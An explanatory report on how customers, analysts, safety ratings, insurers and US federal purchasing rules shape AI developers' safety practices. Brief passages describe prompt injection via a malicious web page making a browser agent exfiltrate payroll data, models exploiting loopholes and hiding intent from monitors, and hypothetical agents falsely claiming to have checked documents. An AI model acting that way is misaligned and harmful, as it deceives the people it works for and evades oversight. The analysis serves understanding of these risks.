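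Skoutaris said the letter had highlighted the same problem, but he did not say it had prompted the project. Security managers at MongoDB and GuidePoint Security led the work. The framework's first version had no certification scheme, so a supplier could claim to follow it without anyone checking. The letter probably helped draw attention to the framework, but there is no good evidence that it made an AI developer change a product.

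### What JPMorgan asks of AI suppliers

JPMorgan revised its rules for suppliers in December 2025. It added requirements that suppliers encrypt all storage media that hold its data, keep a list of the components in all software, and block traffic to known malicious sites. Its summary of the changes covers 20 areas of control, including physical security and customer contact, none of them specifically about AI.

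JPMorgan did ask suppliers about AI behavior two months later. In *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*, Fox (2026) told them to design systems that do not mislead people into thinking they are dealing with a human, and that can label AI-generated content, keep records and allow human oversight. Fox, who works in the bank's purchasing department, explained that JPMorgan relies on these features to meet its own obligations under new AI laws.

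In this case, the law gave a customer its own reason to demand protection for outsiders. But the short letter does not explain how JPMorgan would test a system or what would happen to a supplier that refused.

In a later statement on supplier risk, JPMorganChase repeated Opet's call for continuous evidence and asked for machine-readable "ingredient lists" of software and AI components. It also asked policymakers to supervise the most important suppliers directly, even though few companies have more to spend on checking suppliers themselves. Smaller customers are therefore unlikely to get suppliers to meet these demands through purchasing alone.

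### What developers changed for business customers

AI developers have made their clearest concessions to business customers on data. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in 2023, some companies were worried about how it handled sensitive information. According to ITPro's *ChatGPT Enterprise launches with enhanced data security and record performance*, the product came with encryption, SOC 2 compliance and a promise not to train on customers' data. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to those worries, but the promise already applied to some of its other paid services, and regulators had raised concerns too.

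Comparing businesses with individual users gives better evidence of what corporate customers require. OpenAI doesn't train on an organization's data by default, but individuals have to decide whether to allow it. The most likely reason for the difference is that many businesses would refuse to send trade secrets or client files to a developer that might train on them. A general commitment to privacy can't explain it, because the same company made both rules. Privacy law probably strengthened the customers' demand, since their lawyers would point to duties under it.

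Copyright indemnities followed a similar pattern. Anthropic offered one after other developers had, and according to JD Supra, these indemnities generally do not cover users of free versions. Developers were evidently competing for business customers, though the lawsuits over AI and copyright would have worried those customers anyway.

OpenAI has also widened its audits. Its SOC 2 report for the first half of 2025 covered four products, and the next one covered more products over a full year. Buyers' security teams routinely ask for these reports, so their demand is the most plausible cause. But OpenAI was also launching new products, and it has not published how many sales depended on an audit.

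### Tests for dangerous capabilities and deception

No corporate customer appears to have said publicly that it will buy a model only if the model passes tests for deceiving users or for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Confidential contracts might include such a condition, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms do not, and JPMorgan has not asked for one in its published letters.

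The insurer has little reason of its own to ask about biological weapons, since the victims of an attack would probably be people outside the company. Refusing to buy the model would not stop an attacker with their own account from using it. The insurer may also assume that the developer has already done the work, since leading developers publish system cards describing how they tested a model and what risks they found. Its purchasing staff would also have no certificate to request, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no pass mark for a model's behavior. The independent audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could provide one.

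Deception, by contrast, could hurt the customer directly. An insurer's AI agent might report that it had checked every document in a claim when it had skipped half, and OpenAI's terms would make the insurer responsible for the resulting payment. OpenAI does tell business customers about this kind of risk. Its portal carries news of certificates and also a link to research showing that advanced models exploit loopholes when they can. A second model can catch this by reading their reasoning, but penalizing the "bad thoughts" mostly taught the models to hide their intent. This information is useful to customers, but it doesn't give them the right to have anyone test the model they are buying.

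Customers will therefore probably demand tests for deception before tests for dangerous capabilities. The insurer could already write a fairly simple one by removing an essential document from 50 of 500 old claims, giving the agent all 500, and counting how often it said it had checked a missing document. The contract could then let the insurer leave without penalty if a new version made this false claim more than once.

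## Do analysts, safety ratings and insurers influence which AI systems companies buy?

Few companies can test an AI model thoroughly themselves, so they rely partly on outside advisers and raters. In 2001 the analyst firm Gartner told some clients to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server, and in December 2025 it told companies to block AI browsers altogether.

### Gartner's advice on AI browsers

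An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Thurrott reports that Gartner defines these browsers as having a sidebar that can summarize the open page and an agent that can carry out tasks on websites, including those the user has logged in to. Three Gartner analysts wrote that chief information security officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future," according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. Their advice was for businesses that manage many employees' computers.

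The analysts worried that the sidebar could send whatever an employee had open, such as patient records, to the developer's servers. They also warned of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page manipulate the browser's agent. For example, if an employee logged in to the payroll system asked the browser to compare hotel prices, instructions on a malicious hotel page could make the agent open the payroll system and copy out salaries, using the employee's own access.

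Some of Gartner's reasons for a pause on AI browser use did not involve attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists agents that reason badly and book the wrong flights, and employees who have the browser complete their security training for them. Gartner was therefore advising customers on AI safety as well as security, which is still unusual.

Gartner said customers could accept some of the risk if they assessed the AI service behind a browser and judged its protections good enough. Will Tran of Spin.AI, a security company, told TechNewsWorld that such an assessment would be extremely hard because developers don't let customers audit a model's training data or how it processes prompts.

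### Did anyone act on it?

No company appears to have announced that it blocked AI browsers because of Gartner, though companies rarely publicize such settings. Hurley (2025), in *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy*, reported in November that technology staff at some companies were already considering a block.

Employees were already using AI browsers without waiting for permission. AllMind's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner*, a summary of a press report, cites the security company Cyberhaven's finding that 27.7 percent of organizations had at least one Atlas user. That figure includes companies with only one user, but Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called Gartner's advice futile because the technology was already everywhere in business. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that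 blanket bans rarely last and that companies should assess each service instead.

Later that December, OpenAI announced stronger defenses against prompt injection in Atlas and conceded that the problem would probably never be fully solved. This was consistent with Gartner's view, but it is poor evidence of Gartner's influence, because security researchers had been publishing attacks on AI browsers for months and OpenAI needed to respond to those anyway. Another supplier, Palo Alto Networks, cited Gartner's advice in *Prisma Browser* to promote its own browser for businesses, much as a Toronto firm had used the 2001 note to advertise moves to Apache.

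### A warning without a safer substitute

In 2001 Gartner named Apache and iPlanet as alternatives to Microsoft's web server, whereas in 2025 it told customers to avoid AI browsers altogether. The 2025 advice was easier to follow, since a company could keep its existing browser and had no applications to move. But it put less pressure on any one developer, because a customer following it would have blocked both Perplexity's and OpenAI's browsers even if only Perplexity had fixed its flaws.

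Ordinary browsers may not remain an alternative to AI browsers for long, because they are gaining AI features too. Thurrott noted that Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows, already met Gartner's definition of an AI browser and that Google was adding agents to Chrome. Palo Alto Networks, which sells a browser itself, argued that companies could easily block Comet or Atlas but would find it much harder to restrict Chrome. Gartner (2025) estimated in April that fewer than 10 percent of organizations had adopted secure enterprise browsers, which give employers more control over what staff do online.

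The 2001 note also gave Microsoft a clearer target, which was a rewritten and publicly tested web server. Developers could not tell from the 2025 advice which repair would win back their customers, because the advice would apply until companies could manage the risks adequately. Gartner expected that even understanding those risks would take "years, not months," and thought nobody was likely to eliminate them.

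### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

Public ratings distinguish between developers. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read public documents, test results and companies' survey answers, then grade each company in each area. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades.

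| Developer | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

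The overall grade can mislead a buyer. Meta ranks fourth overall, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score higher on current harms, the area that probably matters most to a company offering its customers a chatbot. Existential safety, which concerns losing control of very capable AI, has little to do with that company's own losses. The current harms grade also reflects the reviewers' concern about military work, and a defense contractor might not count such work against a developer.

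Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. If all seven reviewers count equally, one of them could have restored OpenAI's C+ by grading it one step higher throughout, such as B instead of B-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so buyers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Several reviewers also lead or founded groups that campaign on AI, which gives a low-scoring company an excuse to dismiss the result.

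eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises buyers to treat the index as a guide to how a supplier governs itself. A good grade doesn't show how a model will behave, or resist attack, in a particular company's systems. eWeek suggests that purchasing teams ask for current test results and for an explanation of any major change to a developer's safety commitments.

Reviewers who ranked AI developers on safety found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, but they still ranked Anthropic first. A customer that simply buys from the top-ranked developer gives it no reason to restore the promise, because it only has to stay ahead of the others.

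### What the transparency index counts

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses stricter rules but measures disclosure rather than safety. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, giving one point for each item a company disclosed adequately. The items range from training data and energy use to risk tests and usage policies. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

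IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. The two years are hard to compare because the researchers kept only nine items unchanged, made some of the others stricter, and scored six companies that had not submitted a report. In 2024, every company had submitted one. Still, some of the decline is real, since certain companies stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before.

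A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. DeepSeek, which the Future of Life Institute gave a failing grade, earned 44 percent of the points for disclosing its computing resources, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. Buyers would learn more from the items on risk. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

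Suppliers that focus on business customers did much better than the rest, with IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs taking the top three places. This could mean that corporate buyers insist on disclosure, but the sample is small and probably skewed. Only four of the 13 companies had this focus, and the fourth, Amazon, scored slightly below average. Microsoft and Cohere, which also sell heavily to businesses, declined to take part. One company that refused told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms serving businesses.

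Wan and colleagues think that the biggest American developers want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. Five of them, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored in the middle. If large customers were choosing suppliers by transparency, at least one of the five would probably have tried to score well above the others. No large buyer appears to have required its suppliers to earn a minimum grade in either index.

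### Why capability rankings are easier to use

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs the same tests on competing models, combines the results into an Intelligence Index, and publishes them with each model's price and speed. A company that processes 100,000 documents a month can calculate that a model costing 5 cents per document instead of 10 would save it $5,000 a month, but it can't calculate how much the difference between a C+ and a C for safety is worth.

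In 2001 Gartner made security easier to compare by treating it as a cost in staff time. A safety rating would influence more purchases if it included estimates such as how many wrong payments a model makes per thousand and what each one costs to correct.

Capability rankings cover some aspects of safety. One of Artificial Analysis's tests deducts points for wrong answers but not for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses freely scores lower. That matters to a buyer whose staff will act on the answers. The test doesn't measure whether a model would help someone plan an attack.

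Gartner has begun to discourage customers from following capability rankings too closely. In June 2026 its analysts said that the leading models were becoming more alike, according to Computer Weekly's *Gartner warns AI model advantage is shrinking* (2026). They urged technology managers to improve their data quality and their employees' understanding of AI instead of chasing the latest model. If models are becoming interchangeable, customers can be choosier about safety, but they may equally well choose the cheapest model.

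### Why insurers find AI risk hard to price

Insurers can charge companies more to cover a riskier AI model. To set those prices, they need records of past losses, which are scarce for AI, as they were for hacking in 2001. They also have to worry about many customers suffering the same failure at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a $100,000 loss caused by AI. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, there will be between 80 and 120 claims in most years, so the insurer can plan for about $12 million in claims. But if all 10,000 businesses use the same model, one faulty update could harm all of them. If the chance of such an update is 1 percent each year, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer would owe $1 billion at once when it happened. An insurer that couldn't survive that loss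 has good reason to refuse the coverage, even at a premium that looks profitable on average.

Older liability policies often didn't mention AI, so they could cover AI losses that nobody had priced. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made new exclusions available. They let insurers remove claims arising from generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and similar content) from general liability policies. The broadest version excludes claims for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. A narrower version excludes only claims for harms such as defamation, and a third is for policies that cover a company's products and finished work.

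For example, a furniture store's chatbot might give a customer bad instructions for fixing a cabinet to a wall, and the cabinet might fall on someone. Under the broadest exclusion, the store would have to pay the claim itself. Under the narrower one, it would still be covered for the injury, but not for defamation by the chatbot. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a more sweeping exclusion for policies that protect companies against claims over executives' decisions and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. These wordings are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

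### How an exclusion could reach a developer

An exclusion affects a developer only if the customer responds to it. The furniture store must first notice the new wording when it renews its policy. It could then drop the chatbot, buy separate AI cover, or ask the developer to accept the liability. The developer would probably refuse, since standard contracts limit what it owes and a single store has little bargaining power.

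Separate insurance for AI is the most promising way for insurers to influence what companies buy, because the insurer has to decide how risky the model is. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering such policies through the Lloyd's of London insurance market in 2025. It assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular testing.

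The store might pay $300,000 a year for its model and $40,000 for AI cover, but only $25,000 for cover if it switched to a competitor's model that did better in the insurer's tests. Switching would then save $15,000, equal to a 5 percent discount on the model. That might decide the choice between two similar suppliers, and if hundreds of stores received similar quotes, the first developer would have a reason to find out what problems the insurer's tests had found. J.S. Wurzler's surcharge in 2001 was too small to have that effect.

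Critics can fairly object that an exclusion by itself only moves the loss from the insurer to the customer. It doesn't repair the model, and the customer usually can't either. The exclusion also applies equally to careful and careless developers, which was a problem with Gartner's block on AI browsers too. If the customer can't afford to pay, the injured person bears the loss. The law doesn't settle who should pay, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty over whether to hold developers or buyers accountable.

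The argument for exclusions is that when insurers covered AI losses without charging for the risk, they protected customers from the cost of choosing a bad model. Losing that cover might lead a bank with its own risk department to choose independently audited models, as Brundage and colleagues expect, but a small store is more likely to overlook the exclusion or stop using AI for risky tasks. No developer appears to have said that an exclusion led it to change its model. Exclusions are more likely to lead to safer products where insurers also sell the excluded cover separately and base its price on how each model performs.

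## What do US federal purchasing rules require of AI developers?

When federal agencies buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, they must ask suppliers for documents that help show whether the models give truthful and politically neutral answers. Since October 2026, a standard clause in GSA contracts has also restricted what suppliers may do with government data. The clause requires suppliers to tell the government within a week of finding that a change has materially weakened a model's safeguards. Neither rule sets a minimum level of safety for models.

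### The White House memoranda of 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, during the Biden administration, OMB memorandum M-24-10 required agencies to take precautions with AI that could affect people's rights or safety, such as software that controls part of a power grid or helps decide who receives benefits. Agencies had to assess each system's risks, test it in realistic conditions and arrange an independent evaluation. If an agency had not done so by December 2024, it generally had to stop using the system.

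An agency often can't test or monitor a system it has bought unless the supplier cooperates. OMB therefore issued a second memorandum that autumn, M-24-18, on how to build these precautions into purchases. The memorandum also required agencies to share information about the AI they bought. But its contract rules didn't take effect until late March 2025, and OMB replaced both memoranda on April 3, so M-24-18 can't have affected many contracts.

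The Trump administration's replacements kept much of this approach. M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI," and gave agencies a year to start testing such systems, assessing their effects and providing human oversight. It dropped some earlier protections, including a duty to let people opt out of certain automated decisions where practicable. For new purchases from about October 2025, M-25-22 required agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, to avoid depending too heavily on one supplier, and to favor American AI.

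Under all four memoranda, an AI system's risk level depended mainly on how the agency used it. For example, a model that could help someone design a weapon needed no special precautions if the agency used it only to summarize letters.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

OMB's December 2025 memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, covers the content of models' answers. It applies two principles from President Trump's July executive order to any LLM an agency buys, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow them. The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and indicate uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

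The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model may write a one-sided speech in favor of tariffs if an official requests one. But the developer would violate the principle if it secretly instructed the model to praise tariffs and the model did so in a summary of trade figures that should have been neutral.

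Agencies must ask every LLM supplier for at least four things: the acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product; a system card or similar summary of the model or its data; guidance for users; and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work.

An agency may ask for more when it plans a sensitive use, such as a chatbot that answers questions from the public. It can request the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, a description of what the content filters block, and the results of tests for bias. In one such test, a tester might use a pair of prompts to request summaries of a Democratic and a Republican president's records, then check whether the model is equally critical of both. The agency can also ask whether the model was trained abroad,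 even in part, and whether the developer changed it to comply with a foreign government's rules.

OMB told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, "where practicable." The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run a copy of the model. OMB's guidance strongly discourages such demands but doesn't forbid them.

If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default. To support this remedy, OMB told agencies to state in each contract that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment. The rules applied immediately to new solicitations. Where practicable, agencies were to amend existing contracts before extending them, if not sooner. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB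 extends it.

OMB also says in a footnote that agencies may use suppliers' disclosures more broadly when comparing bids, provided the solicitation says so. An agency could therefore favor a developer whose system card contained better evidence that its model didn't deceive users. M-26-04 doesn't require this, and an agency that collects a system card only to look for political bias may pay little attention to the other risks the card describes.

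### GSA's first draft and the question of lawful use

On March 6, 2026, GSA published a draft clause to set standard AI terms for its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of prenegotiated contracts. The draft, 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went well beyond M-26-04. For example, it would limit contractors to American AI, with no component that a foreign company had made or controlled.

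The draft also gave the government a license to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. For example, if a developer's acceptable use policy banned compiling profiles of individuals from social media, the developer could not have relied on that policy to stop an agency that had a lawful reason to compile them.

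GSA added that it was not asking anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could probably have kept refusals its model had learned in training, but would have had to turn off a separate filter that enforced the policy. In December, OMB had told agencies to collect developers' acceptable use policies, which GSA proposed to override three months later. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over a demand to allow use for "all lawful purposes."

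Suppliers objected quickly. The draft departed from GSA's usual practice of accepting commercial software terms, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the government, opposed the ban on foreign components and wanted GSA to exempt contractors that used AI only incidentally or in a supporting role.

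GSA delayed its AI procurement clause and extended the comment deadline to April 3 (Howard, Maynard and colleagues, 2026, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*). GSA (2026) had said it would consider comments but not formally respond to them, and it answered its critics mostly by rewriting the clause.

GSA's second draft, published on June 17, removed both the license for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Published accounts of the final clause do not mention either term returning, but the clause takes precedence over any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service. An acceptable use policy can therefore limit what agencies do with a model, as long as it doesn't contradict another part of the clause.

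### From the June draft to the final clause

GSA asked for comments on the June draft by August 3 and held listening sessions. It then adopted the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations for a class of contracts without first completing formal rulemaking. GSA tells its contracting staff to follow the text of a deviation instead of the published regulation (GSA, 2026).

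The deviation took effect on October 19, 2026. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, K. Sophie Will (2026), a reporter at the news site FedScoop, writes that officials could use it about three weeks before then and may also add it to existing contracts. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which has no date yet.

The final clause covers fewer contractors than the first draft. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to disclose every AI system they used to perform a contract. The October clause applies when the government is buying an LLM, or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and the LLM handles government data. It covers an agency's purchase of a word processor with a built-in AI assistant, but normally not an agency's contract with an accounting firm that audits it and uses a chatbot for the firm's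 own internal emails.

Much of the clause, now titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems," covers data protection. Under the March draft, suppliers could not train models on government data or use it to guide their marketing. They had to keep it apart from other customers' data, restrict employees' access to it and record each time someone saw it. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June draft kept a list of prohibited uses.

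When a contract ends, the supplier must delete government data and anything it custom-built for the government, unless told otherwise. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that this includes backups, temporary copies, and the weights of a model adjusted for the agency.

Records of how the government uses a model can also be sensitive. If an agency that normally asks a few questions a week about one foreign port asks 5,000, the increase could reveal a planned operation, even if no single question is secret. The final clause therefore defines "government usage context" to cover records that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. The definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, proposed at a July listening session.

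### Who in the supply chain has to comply

Many agencies buy AI through another company. For instance, a small software firm might sell an agency a document search tool that relies on a large developer's model. Under the March draft, the software firm was responsible for the developer's compliance. The June draft relied on flow-down, a contractor's duty to pass a contract requirement on to its subcontractors. It set separate duties for four roles (developers, operators, integrators and service providers). Letson and colleagues warned that these duties could reach companies that were not party to the main contract.

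This caused particular trouble for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The chipmaker Nvidia, which also publishes such models, objected that a publisher might have duties over government data it never received, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Since the publisher could not meet those duties, government contractors could not use its model. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how someone else's model behaves.

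Both had a reasonable point, since a company that only resells access to a model can't inspect its training, and a publisher that has given its model away may not know that the government uses it. GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument that duties should fall on companies that handle the data. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract. In the search tool example, the large developer is covered if the tool sends documents to the developer's computers. If the software firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the model's publisher probably isn't covered.

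GSA gave Palantir less of what it wanted. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but now only has to use "best efforts" when vetting AI subcontractors. The contractor must also report a material violation to the government within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

By June, GSA had also replaced the general ban on foreign AI with screening based on risk, a change welcomed by PSC (2026), an association of government contractors. Under the final clause, contractors need not pass down the foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose code and training data are public. This exception doesn't cover models whose developers release only the weights. That limit makes some sense for security, since outsiders can check training data for signs of tampering only if the developer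 releases it. But it excludes most of the best-known open-weight models, whose developers keep their training data private.

### When a developer loosens a model's safeguards

Suppose an agency orders an AI assistant directly from its developer through GSA for $2 million. Customers have complained about needless refusals, so on June 1 the developer updates the model to refuse fewer questions about computer security. On June 4 the developer finds in its own tests that the model has also become much more likely to explain how to break into a hospital's network.

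Under the clause, the developer has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes answers more biased, less truthful or worse in some other way. Zava stresses that the period starts when the contractor identifies the change. The developer therefore has until June 11, ten days after the update. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the developer evaluated it, and any negative effects the developer found.

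The agency can then run its own tests on the version its employees use. For example, out of 500 requests that the agency never wants the model to fulfill, the model might have fulfilled 10 before the update and 70 afterward. The agency may stop using the model immediately. The March and June drafts allowed it to suspend use until the supplier had dealt with the problem, but Will reports that the final clause lets the government suspend use "at any time."

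Ending the contract for cause would be harder. The clause requires developers to report weaker safeguards but doesn't appear to forbid them. A developer that reported the change on time could argue that it had done what the contract required. The agency's case would be much stronger if the developer had found the problem on June 4 and didn't report it until August. The June draft also required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

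If the agency terminates for cause, the developer may owe the cost of removing the system, called decommissioning costs. GSA capped these at 25 percent of the affected order, or $500,000 in this example. If removing the assistant cost $700,000, the agency would have to pay the other $200,000. In March there was no cap, but the developer would have owed these costs only if it had failed to follow the two neutrality principles. PilieroMazza explains that in June the official in charge of each contract was to fill in the limit. A large developer could easily afford $500,000, so it would probably worry more about losing the rest of the order and having other agencies learn why.

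The seven-day rule also depends on developers looking for problems. A developer that doesn't test its updates may never identify the weaker safeguard, in which case the seven days never begin. A developer can also decide that a change wasn't material. The agency's own tests are therefore the main check on whether the developer's notices are complete. In our example, the agency could discover the change on June 2 if it ran its 500 requests every night.

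Buying through a reseller adds another delay, because the reseller may not learn of an update until the developer announces it or the agency complains. The clause explicitly accounts for this problem when a model is withdrawn. Normally, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try a replacement alongside the old model for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. But if another company withdraws the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the replacement when it becomes available.

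Even with these gaps, federal agencies get more from developers than most companies do. The standard OpenAI and Anthropic contracts described earlier did not clearly require notice when a model's judgment changed. Zava advises private buyers to ask for similar terms when they renew their contracts. If enough of them did, developers might find it simplest to send every business customer the same notice.

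### Testing by the government

The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. In the March draft, it could run them at any time, keep its questions secret and decide whether to share the results. Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft still allowed unannounced tests, though PilieroMazza found that the government would have to disclose enough information for the contractor to correct a problem.

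ACT (2026), a technology trade group, asked GSA to give suppliers a general description of its tests when they signed a contract and not to change that description later. The government has a good reason to keep the exact questions secret, because a developer that knew the 500 requests in our example could train its model to refuse only those. But the government could describe the subjects it tests and the score it expects without revealing the questions. ACT's proposal would have made the requirement clearer to suppliers without weakening the tests much, although a description that could never change would soon be out of date.

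Secrecy matters more because some of what the government may test is hard to define. M-26-04 at least describes neutrality. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, who supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could label content ideological in order to refuse to work with a supplier.

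Running good tests also takes skill, and agencies without skilled staff might not use their right to test. GSA has avoided one weakness of OMB's 2007 Windows settings by writing the clause into its contracts itself instead of relying on each agency to add it. But agency staff still have to write the AI tests, read the results and decide what to do about them.

### What suppliers and scholars still dispute

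GSA removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles" from the final clause. The clause now requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to make a model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request. Tillipman welcomed the changes, which she said reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the unbiased AI requirement was, but she recognized that GSA could not abandon it completely because the executive order was still in force.

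Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the shorter version would do much less harm, but warned that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly and pressure a supplier. This risk seems real, because the government can suspend a model at any time without first showing that the supplier broke the contract. A developer that depended on federal business might change its model's answers on a political subject after an informal complaint, and outsiders might not find out.

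Suppliers' remaining objections are mostly commercial. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause, arguing that GSA had no independent authority to make a governmentwide rule and that the obligations were incompatible with normal practice in the AI market. PSC wanted GSA to phase in the requirements and reduce the cost of complying. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw "many improvements" in the final version but thought parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the government market. Some companies had warned over the summer that they might seek federal contracts outside GSA.

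A GSA spokesperson replied that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had used the comments to reduce duplicated work, clarify definitions and make the clause more commercially workable. The record mostly supports this. Between March and October, GSA gave up the lawful-use license, narrowed the clause's scope, relaxed the rules on foreign AI and limited contractors' liability. But PSC had also asked GSA to phase in the final clause, which it did not do, and GSA strengthened its right to suspend a model.

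Suppliers could bargain with GSA because the government wanted their products. If the leading developers had refused to sign, agencies would have had to use weaker models or buy some other way. This bargaining power gave the industry some protection against a demand to weaken its usage restrictions, but it could just as easily help developers resist a demand for stronger safeguards.

### Security, neutrality and AI safety

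The final clause combines three kinds of duty that benefit different groups. Agencies benefit most from the security terms, while the safety terms could also protect outsiders.

| Purpose | Main duties in the final clause | Important omission |
|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy | Limit access to government data, delete it at the end, report material violations within 72 hours | Little about what the model will do for an authorized user |
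| Accuracy and neutrality | Make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity, provide documents on request, accept tests for bias | No clear definition of ideological content |
| AI safety | Report weaker safeguards within seven days, try to offer a trial of replacement models, provide records of an agent's actions, accept safety tests | No minimum level of safeguards and no required test for dangerous capabilities |

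Some terms belong in more than one row. For example, an AI agent's records could help an agency trace either a break-in or a mistake. The contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, including the sources it retrieved and which model handled each task. Zava quotes the clause's warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning." The records could show that an agent reported checking 200 files but opened only 120, but not whether it meant to deceive anyone.

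The security duties are the most detailed and the easiest to check. An agency can ask a supplier to confirm in writing that it has deleted the agency's files, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough. The difference is partly because GSA set out to protect government data, while the neutrality terms came from the White House. The duty to report weaker safeguards was in the March draft and stayed in both revisions, so suppliers apparently found it tolerable.

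That duty is still the most useful one for AI safety, because it gives an outside party a reason to look at a model soon after it becomes less safe. It may also benefit people outside the government, since developers often sell the same underlying model to many customers. But the agency decides how to respond, and it has only a limited interest in protecting others. If the assistant in our example explained how to attack hospitals, the agency could protect its own reputation by suspending the assistant, while the developer kept selling the same model to everyone else.

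### How European public buyers handle it

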